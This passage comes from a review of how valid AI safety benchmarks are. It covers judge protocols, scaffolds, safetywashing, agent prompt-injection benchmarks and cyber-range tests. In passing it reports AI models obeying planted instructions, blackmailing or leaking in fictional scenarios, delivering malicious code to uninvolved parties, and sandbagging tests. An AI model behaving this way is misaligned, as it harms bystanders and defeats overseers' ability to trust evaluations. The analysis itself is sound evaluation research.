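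The formula also treats every pass and fail as correct. If a lenient judge adds ten points to a score, the interval shifts with it but stays about as wide.

### Swapping the prompts and the judge

To measure the effect of such choices, Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated five safety benchmarks into their prompts and their judging protocols. A protocol consists of a judge model, its instructions, a scale and a threshold for calling an answer unsafe. The researchers collected one answer to every prompt from each of 13 open models and rated every answer under all five protocols. This gave 25 combinations of prompt set and protocol, five of which are the benchmarks as released. Because they applied all five protocols to the same answers, differences between the protocols' ratings come from the judging alone.

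The five judges look for different things. The table shows how they rated the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions.

| Judging protocol | Judge model | What makes an answer unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It answers the question to some degree | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | It complies, with specific and convincing content | 0.45 |
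| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | It raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | It rates 4 or 5 out of 5 for violating policy | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | It contains specific harmful details | 0.12 |

The same answers score 97% unsafe under one protocol and 12% under another. Both figures may be accurate under their own rules, since an answer can engage with a forbidden question without giving harmful detail. But a reader who sees "97% unsafe" without the rule will badly misjudge these models. The ForbiddenQuestions judge also gave nearly every model the same rating, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model comparison.

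They did not separate the effect of the judge model from the effect of its instructions. However, three of the protocols in the table use GPT-4o-mini, and their rates range from 0.29 to 0.45. The differences among those three must come from the instructions, scale or threshold.

Across the whole experiment, the median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 when the judge changed with the prompts fixed, and 0.099 when the prompts changed with the judge fixed. The judge mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. I would not be surprised if the prompts mattered more with another set of benchmarks.

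Either change moves a score far more than the sampling error calculated above. The smaller of the two standard deviations, 0.099, is about four times the standard error of 0.0235.

The JailbreakBench judge's results varied least from one set of prompts to another (a standard deviation of 0.056, against 0.142 for StrongREJECT), which Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute to the fact that it strictly requires specific harmful details. A judge that calls few answers unsafe also has less room to vary, which may be part of the reason. Judges disagreed most about the answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had filtered for toxic wording, and least where the makers had chosen prompts with specific, checkable answers.

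Many of the disputed answers are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. A model might explain how surveillance cameras can expose private information, or decline a request and then discuss the topic at length. Some judges penalize any substantial explanation, while others look for steps that someone could follow.

### Which rankings survive

A harsh judge may lower every model's score equally, leaving the ranking unchanged. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings, which exclude the ForbiddenQuestions judge, were about equally stable at the safe and unsafe ends, and Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest models. In the middle, one model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places depending on the combination of prompts and judge, while another finance model and a medical model each moved by six. This instability is a problem for buyers because they are more often choosing between models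 in the middle, and they rarely need a benchmark to reject a model with its refusals removed.

The comparison of individual harms follows the multitrait-multimethod test, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced to psychology in 1959. Here, the traits are kinds of harm and the methods are benchmarks. A harm passes if different benchmarks' results for it agree more closely than a single benchmark's results for different harms.

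Fraud passes because models' fraud rankings correlate more strongly across benchmarks (0.842 on average) than with their rankings for other harms within a benchmark (0.813). For privacy, the figures are 0.290 and 0.685, so a model's privacy ranking in one benchmark is a poor predictor of its privacy ranking in another, and a much better predictor of its ranking on other harms in the same benchmark.

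Four categories pass, all narrowly, with fraud having the largest margin. Three others (illegal activity, malware and financial advice) fail by about 0.03 or less. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of around 0.1, so these seven categories are hard to tell apart. The within-benchmark figure of 0.813 also means that models that help with fraud tend to help with everything else, so fraud is barely distinct from other harms. Privacy, political campaigning, and hate, harassment and violence fail by 0.33 or more, which is harder to attribute to noise. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by their labels, so one explanation is that benchmark makers include different kinds of request under "privacy".

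### How far judges agree with each other

Judges with different instructions should be expected to disagree, but a single judge can be consistent when it repeats the same task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to judge six leading models' answers to 500 prompts. Some of the prompts were harmful, but most were harmless and only sounded alarming. When Gemini rated 10,870 answers again, it gave the same label 98.3% of the time.

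Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, agreed with Gemini on 94.7% of 3,451 records. Some of this agreement is luck, because two judges who often give the same label will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 63%, so kappa was (0.947 − 0.629) / (1 − 0.629) ≈ 0.86, which is high. A third judge, GPT-5.2, had a kappa of only 0.49 with the original labels on about 50 answers to the same kind of prompt. That sample was small and weighted towards long answers, which may be harder to classify.

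Agreement between judges does not show that they are right, because they may share a bias. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If two judges both favor apologies, their kappa, a measure of agreement, will be high. Human ratings can reveal such an error if they cover the kinds of answer that current models give.

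Cruder scoring methods can distort results much more. Gringras had earlier used a program that detected refusals by keywords, and its kappa with Gemini was 0.35. It would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but a program still has to find the answer in the model's response. Llama 4 often reasons at length before giving its final answer. When Gringras scored the last option named in each response instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ, the test of social bias, rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

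### The software around the model

Most safety benchmarks send a prompt straight to the model. Products usually add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, divides up its tasks or has it check its own work. Gringras compared direct use with three scaffolds on four benchmarks, covering refusals, social bias, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gringras published the analysis plan before collecting the data, and the final dataset has 60,112 scored answers.

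When used directly, models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time. Two scaffolds hardly changed this rate. It was 75.1% when the model could use simple tools in a loop, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticized the first. A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate to 68.6%. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model answer them, and a final call combines the results.

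These averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The seven-point drop under map-reduce comes from one scaffold design combined with one kind of test, so it doesn't show how much less safe map-reduce makes models in general. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the sub-questions usually left out the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 items, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the points they had lost, though Llama 4 recovered none. In a small trial on 50 bias questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with the map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a version from LangChain, a widely used toolkit. The LangChain version includes the original question in every call.

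The answer format affects scores even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open-ended form, and the score on bias questions rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. The score on MMLU, an exam in academic subjects, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple-choice form, with 57% non-sycophantic answers to Opus's 42%, but Opus led GPT-5.2 by 75% to 60% in open-ended form. Some of these gaps may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

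Opus also helped build the software for these experiments, which might have favoured it in ways that are hard to detect. When Opus is excluded from the results, the drop under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main result does not depend on Opus.

### How much of a score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles several sources of error at once, such as models doing unusually well or badly under particular conditions. If every model takes every benchmark under every scaffold, the standard formula for the generalizability coefficient is:

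G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ/nₛ + σ²ₘᵦ/nᵦ + σ²ₘₛᵦ/(nₛnᵦ))

- σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' underlying averages.
- σ²ₘₛ and σ²ₘᵦ are the variances that arise because particular models suit particular scaffolds (s) or benchmarks (b).
- σ²ₘₛᵦ is the remaining variance, specific to a model, scaffold and benchmark together.
- nₛ and nᵦ are the numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks in the average.

A benchmark that is equally hard for every model does not lower G, because it does not change how the models rank. Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. These figures are weak evidence about reliability, because much of the 15.1% comes from the sycophancy test being hard and the bias test being easy.

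For a composite of the four benchmarks and four conditions, Gringras estimated G at 0.251. The estimated variance between models was 0.00069, a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A G of 0.251 implies an error variance of about 0.0021, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. On these estimates, a new choice of benchmarks and scaffolds would typically move a model's average by more than the models differ from one another. Most of the error comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, so adding benchmarks raises G. With 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected G is 0.51.

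The 95% interval for G, however, runs from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be useless for ranking models or very good at it. Gringras got the interval by repeatedly resampling the only five models with complete data. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before the study's exclusions lowers it to zero. The study therefore does not prove that composite safety scores are unreliable. Gringras concludes only that the result does not support using such a composite to decide whether to release a model, which seems right, since anyone who wants to rely on a score needs evidence that it is reliable.

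Testing more models would narrow the interval, unless they were all related to one another, as many entries are on the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied. Adding a few very unsafe models to the five would increase the variance between models and raise G, but the test would be no better at separating the leading ones.

A more basic problem is that the formula counts a model's uneven results across benchmarks as error. That makes sense if the benchmarks are interchangeable measures of one attribute. But if bias and sycophancy are separate attributes, as copyright and dangerous requests seem to be within HarmBench, the unevenness is real information about the model.

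### Faulty tests or different risks

The same doubt applies to the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of models, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, which suggests that some of the rankings ran in opposite directions. Even if the risks are separate, two sound tests of the same risk should agree.

Two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, do test the same risk, that an agent will obey malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. But 10 of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, meaning no attack succeeded, so it hardly ranks them. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, has a similar problem. Each model attempted 50 tasks, and eight models scored between 0.04 and 0.12 with overlapping confidence intervals, so much of their order is probably noise.

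According to Li and colleagues, planted instructions in AgentDojo succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the same models resisted every attack in InjecAgent. They interpret this as a real weakness of capable agents, which follow all instructions, including planted ones. They also point out that the models rank in a similar order in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces.

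Alternatively, the AgentDojo scores may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which is correct only if a high security score means that attacks failed. If it means that they succeeded, the three models resisted every attack on both benchmarks. The workplaces would agree with one another either way. Recomputing W from the published, rounded scores gives about 0.15 with AgentDojo as reported and about 0.45 with it reversed, before any correction for ties. Until someone checks the scale's direction, the comparison is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict each other.

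Some of the disagreement does not depend on AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.06 on AgentHarm, but it broke rules in 45% of runs on ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets. Llama 4 Maverick obeyed planted instructions in 42% of InjecAgent's cases, by far the worst result, but had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. These gaps are too large for sampling error, and following malicious instructions and breaking rules under pressure are plausibly separate problems. Settling this would require at least two working tests of each risk, run on the same models, to allow a multitrait-multimethod comparison.

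### What a score report must state

Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that rules such as the EU AI Act require developers to evaluate their models but often do not specify what counts as valid evidence. A developer can therefore choose the prompts, judge and threshold, and could try several combinations and publish the most flattering result. They recommend disclosing every protocol the evaluators considered, along with the judge's version, instructions, scale, threshold and calibration evidence.

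For the 67% score at the start of this section, an adequate statement might look like this invented one:

> The model passed 67% of 400 harmful requests (95% interval for item sampling: 62% to 72%). We used the March version through its API, with no system prompt, tools or scaffold, and collected one open-ended answer per request. The judge failed any answer containing specific harmful details, and agreed with human raters on 92% of 300 answers. The same answers scored 51% under a stricter rule that fails any partial help. The model also refused 9% of harmless requests. We tried no other protocols.

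The last few sentences matter more than the interval because they show how far the result depends on the rule and whether the model achieved it by refusing too much. A fuller version would separately report results for each kind of harm, along with how the evaluators treated blank or unreadable answers and any signs that the model recognized the test. For an agent, it would also list the available tools and permissions. Such details are often missing even from the tests themselves. Of the 45 agent-safety resources that Li and colleagues catalogued, 26 lacked basic facts such as the number of tasks or tools.

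Some of this is expensive, particularly the human ratings. Applying a second judging rule to existing answers costs little because it doesn't require rerunning the model. If two models swap ranks when the rule changes, the evaluators should report that the test cannot distinguish between them.

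## Whether safety scores measure safety or general capability

Suppose a developer releases a larger model that scores ten points higher than its predecessor on a truthfulness test. If scores on this test go up whenever models become more capable, the developer could have gained the ten points without doing any safety work. Users may still benefit, but the gain alone does not show that any safety work succeeded.

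Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely dozens of safety measures correlate with general capability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In some BBQ questions, the passage states the answer, so they mostly test reading comprehension, and scores on them correlate at 0.77 with capability. BBQ's creators included these questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting scores on them as a safety metric. This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

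### Extracting a capability score

Ren and colleagues ran 26 openly available chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. With PC₁ as the list of weights, the score is:

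capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 71% of the variance in the table. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, so a single capability score is still a fair summary.

Ren and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between capability scores and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always means safer. They count any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

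| Area | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Supervising stronger models | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Misleading or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Social bias | BBQ (ambiguous), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −0.37 to 0.33 |
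| Resisting jailbreaks | HarmBench with three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.53 to −0.46 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Model-written questions | −0.67 |
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. The correlations differed between areas of safety, so it makes little sense to ask whether "safety" in general follows capability. This difference fits the later finding by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues that truthfulness and strictness of refusal are almost unrelated (correlation of 0.01).

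WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safe, so more capable models, which know more, almost automatically score as less safe. Their extra knowledge does increase what someone misusing them could extract, but the test doesn't measure whether a model would share it.

The clearest example of a flawed measure is the Brier score, when it is used to measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The score averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But their Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24, because the formula also rewards accuracy.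 Across chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues removed the part of the score that rewards accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.20.

### Correlations that changed with the models

The 26 models came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen1.5. Even with 26 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7. Low correlations are therefore hard to tell from moderate ones, though figures such as 0.89 are far above the boundary between them.

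The correlation between capability and safety scores also depends on how the models were trained. On HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people, it was −0.79 for base models, which have not yet gone through chat training, but only −0.31 for chat models. Weak base models probably resist many attacks because they can't write a usable answer, and refusal training then adds resistance that depends less on capability. A correlation found in one set of models therefore may not hold for another, even on the same benchmark.

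adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, expected some correlations to change. They noted that TruthfulQA had become more closely tied to capability as models improved, and thought sycophancy might follow. Later evidence is mixed:

- *BrokenMath* (2025) asked 11 models to prove false theorems. Stronger models went along less often (a correlation of −0.68 between performance and sycophancy), though GPT-5 still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements.
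- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how one-sidedly 102 models supported users' decisions, and found no significant trend by release date since 2024.
- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise states as true. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty.

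A stronger model is more likely to detect that a theorem is false, which would explain the first result. Being able to identify the truth does less to prevent flattery or lying for an advantage. The 2024 figure for sycophancy should therefore not be applied to current models or other kinds of flattery.

### An audit of agent benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using the official code and scorers on up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024–25. Three of the benchmarks were also in Li and colleagues' comparison: AgentHarm, which uses harmful tasks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which use planted instructions. In the fourth, R-Judge, a model judges whether each of 571 records of agents at work is safe or unsafe.

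Scores were available for 22 models on InjecAgent, 21 on R-Judge, 19 on AgentHarm, and only five on AgentDojo, which is too few to analyse. Eighteen models had scores on all of the first three. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging results on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge.

They also collected three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success at customer-service tasks, how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and jailbreak safety (how a model handles 50 forbidden prompts under each of three jailbreak templates). They later extended the last two to about 40 models from 12 developers.

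| Score | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | Expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, F1 | 0.76 | |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.71 | |
| R-Judge, specificity | 0.16 | |
| Task success | 0.60 | |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Jailbreak safety | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The R-Judge rows use MMLU alone as the measure of capability, and the other rows use the average of both tests. For the other two benchmarks, a rough calculation from the published scores of the 18 shared models gives a correlation with developers' reported GPQA results of about 0.29 for InjecAgent and 0.12 for AgentHarm.

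These results partly support the 2024 finding. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize danger, much as ETHICS tests moral knowledge, and its main scores rise with capability. Resistance to harmful requests follows capability much less closely.

But the audit weakens the idea that each benchmark has a fixed correlation with capability. The three R-Judge figures come from the same answers. F1, the headline metric, rewards catching unsafe records, while specificity is the share of safe records a model correctly labels safe. Specificity's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20.

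The metric least correlated with capability is not always the best one. On R-Judge, a model that calls everything safe would get perfect specificity and miss every danger. F1 has the opposite fault, because a model that calls everything unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks that do not correlate with capability, but they warn that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality.

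The blackmail correlation also changed, from −0.44 among the original 21 models to 0.07 among the 19 new ones. Wang and colleagues cannot rule out chance, because the interval for the change between the original and expanded panels includes zero. They also planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and they treat the whole study as exploratory.

### Developers with similar capability

Capability does not explain large differences between developers. At about the same capability score, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail and leaks test and 57% on the jailbreak test. Excluding one developer at a time gave ranges of 27% to 39% for the first test and 41% to 69% for the second.

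More capable models were not consistently safer among models from the same developer either. Capability and safety were positively correlated for Anthropic and OpenAI on both tests, at 0.59 to 0.71, but negatively correlated for Google, Meta and Mistral. Each correlation is based on only four to eight models, so it is weak evidence on its own. Together, the correlations still make it hard to argue that models become safer simply by becoming more capable.

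The differences may come from better safety training, but there are other possible explanations. Knowledge tests may miss skills that matter in these scenarios, and some of the safety may come from outside the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned perfect scores entirely because filters in the developers' APIs blocked the prompts before they reached the models. A customer using the same API gets that protection, but the score doesn't measure how the model itself would respond.

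### Predicting jailbreak safety

If a safety benchmark measures more than capability, its scores should predict some other safety outcome among equally capable models. Wang and colleagues tested this with partial correlations. They ranked the models on the benchmark, the outcome and capability, used the capability ranks to predict the other two sets of ranks, and correlated the errors in the two sets of predictions.

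AgentHarm had a partial correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak safety across 19 models. The partial correlations for InjecAgent (0.21) and R-Judge specificity (−0.11) were too small to distinguish from zero. No benchmark reliably predicted whether models would succeed at tasks or avoid blackmail.

The AgentHarm result is good evidence that its scores reflect more than academic knowledge. It is weaker evidence about safety in general, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The models were also related, so Wang and colleagues resampled by developer rather than by model and got a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

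Two models, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, have no AgentHarm score because they did not complete a valid run. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores for the two models, in steps of 0.01, and the partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But when they gave both models a score of 0.90, the interval for the correlation ran from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero. The finding is therefore firm only for models that can run the test.

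Invalid outputs are a bigger problem for InjecAgent because weaker models produce more of them. The share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated at 0.55 with capability. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 116 valid outputs out of 300 and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score falls to 12% if invalid outputs count as successful attacks and rises to 74% if they count as safe, so the second method rewards models for failing to produce valid outputs.

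### When inability looks like safety

The same problem can arise without missing data. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, despite being one of the weakest of the 18 models on GPQA. Refusals may account for some of this result, but the score does not distinguish refusal from inability.

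In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether phone agents avoid harm by choosing a safe action or by failing to act effectively. They took 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a payment screen that appears when the user has only asked to download a song. They recorded whether an agent took a safe action (asking the user first), took an unsafe one (paying), or did nothing useful. One agent, AutoGLM, caused no harm in 90.5% of cases but took the safe action in only 19.0%. In the rest of its harmless cases, it tapped somewhere irrelevant or otherwise failed to do anything useful.

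Across eight agents, general phone skill correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but at only 0.24 with choosing safely when the agent did act. The second correlation depends heavily on one agent, AutoGLM, and rises to about 0.71 without it, so these results do not show whether more skilled agents choose more safely.

A model can also seem less sycophantic than it is because it lacks ability. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models wrong hints on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never constructed an argument for the hinted answer, while GPT-5.1 did so eight times. But GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24–32% of the time on an easier set, so it was apparently too weak to justify the wrong answers on the hard problems.

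### What a high correlation means

A high correlation with capability has at least three possible explanations. The measure may be flawed, as with the Brier score. Greater capability may cause safer behaviour, since an agent has to understand a payment screen before it can recognize the risk. Or capability and safety may both rise over time because newer models have had more compute and more safety training. A reader raised this last possibility in reply to adamk and colleagues, and adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link.

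Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human-rights situations, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models better at following instructions generally acted more safely on long computer tasks, even with failed runs excluded. This is consistent with better instruction following making models safer, but the stronger models may also have had better safety training. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.10) between general capability and whether models choose dangerous tools.

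If capability does improve a kind of safety, the benchmark may be sound and the gain real. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should therefore work on problems that larger models will not solve anyway. But a buyer choosing an agent to handle payments wants one that avoids unauthorized purchases, and has little reason to care whether it does so because of better training or better visual perception.

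### What controlling for capability can settle

Whether to adjust a safety score for capability depends on the score's purpose. Adjustment helps when a developer wants credit for safety work that improved safety more than greater capability alone would have. It can mislead a buyer because it subtracts any safety that capability provides.

Even for the first purpose, the adjustment accounts only for measured capabilities. MMLU and GPQA do not test planning or tool use, so what looks like safety after adjustment may be skill at operating software. Random error in the capability tests also leaves some of the influence of capability in the adjusted score.

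Small samples limit what a null result can show. With 18 models, Wang and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. Across their first seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognizing safe ones, but across all 18 the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

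Adding models from the same few developers helps less than one would expect from the larger sample. Resampling whole developers, as Wang and colleagues do, or whole model families, as Desai and colleagues do, gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it doesn't make up for having so few independent developers.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by training two copies of the same model, one with the new safety method and one without, and comparing them on both safety and capability tests. If safety improves while capability stays the same, greater capability is unlikely to explain the gain. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model constant would be enough, because researchers have dropped similar controls once a metric became popular. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

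## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

The studies described so far mostly compare tests with other tests, but people who release, buy or regulate a model need evidence that predicts what it will do in use. A score supports such a prediction only if the test prompts resemble real requests, the test conditions resemble deployment, and the model in use is the one that was tested.

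### Where the prediction can fail

The mix of prompts in a test can differ from the mix of requests in real use. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests made directly and 80% of those framed as stories. If nine in ten test prompts are direct and the rest are framed as stories, the model fails 2.9% of the test. If half of real harmful requests are framed as stories, the same model fails 10.5% of them. Testers who know the real mix can reweight their results to match it. Developers can estimate the mix from their logs, but outsiders usually can't.

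*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognize tests, uses the term "ecological validity" for the match between test conditions and deployment, and treats it as separate from construct validity. These conditions include the software around the model, the model's permissions, the length of its tasks, and whether it recognizes a test. A mismatch can bias the prediction in either direction. The product may be safer than the test suggested if it has filters that the test lacked, or less safe if it has access to a customer's email that the test never gave.

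A score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone uninvolved in the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The older model's score would have been little help in predicting the newer one's. Giving an unchanged model new tools raises the same problem, because nobody has tested that combination.

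### Failing to show a dangerous capability

Most safety scores concern what a model tends to do. Dangerous-capability tests concern what it can do when someone tries to get it to, such as breaking into a company's network. A success shows that the model can do this under the test conditions, while a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to with their prompts, tools and budget. The result is therefore a lower bound on the capability, and how informative that bound is depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing the capability out.

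A test with few attempts can miss what a model is able to do. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Ten failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and an attacker who can make a hundred attempts could succeed even if the rate were much lower.

A model may also fail because it refuses, so testers often switch off its safeguards. It may instead underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* treats sandbagging as one way a model that detects a test can appear less dangerous than it is. A negative result is stronger evidence if the testers state their budget and show that increasing it no longer improved the results.

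Even if a model fails a test after good elicitation, a newer version may soon pass it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview solved a simulated industrial control system test in 3 of 10 tries, after every earlier model had failed. On a simulated corporate network, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and the earlier one in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

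### Reading the Zero Energy result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of the institute's hardest hacking test to date. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems without human help.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

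*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. Several of them are reasons the models would look more dangerous in the test than they would be against a well-defended company.

| Condition of the test | Likely bias as a forecast of real attacks |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Too high for ordinary public use, about right for an attacker who has got around the safeguards |
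| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Too high for a network with active defenders |
| A Windows security feature was off | Too high for networks that use it |
| A setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended | Too high |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear, since these can add both weaknesses and defences |
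| No human guided the models, and a better scaffold or bigger budget might have helped | Too low |

The result is a lower bound on what the models could do against this network, since more effort could only have improved it. They could still do worse against real companies, because some of the test conditions made the task easier.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. More successful runs would raise that lower bound but wouldn't show how the models would do against a security team. It also matters why some of GPT-6 Astra's runs didn't finish, because a technical fault wouldn't count against the model, while exhausting the budget would be closer to a failure.

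The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust, because Sol was presumably tested under the same easy conditions and still failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security firm Irregular produced with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra also outperformed Sol in a separate test, solving 86 of 226 hacking challenges to Sol's 34.

According to Constantin, AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. That rating concerns what the models can do, so testing them without safeguards is appropriate. A claim that the models would breach a typical bank needs another test in which defenders respond.

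### Recognizing a test

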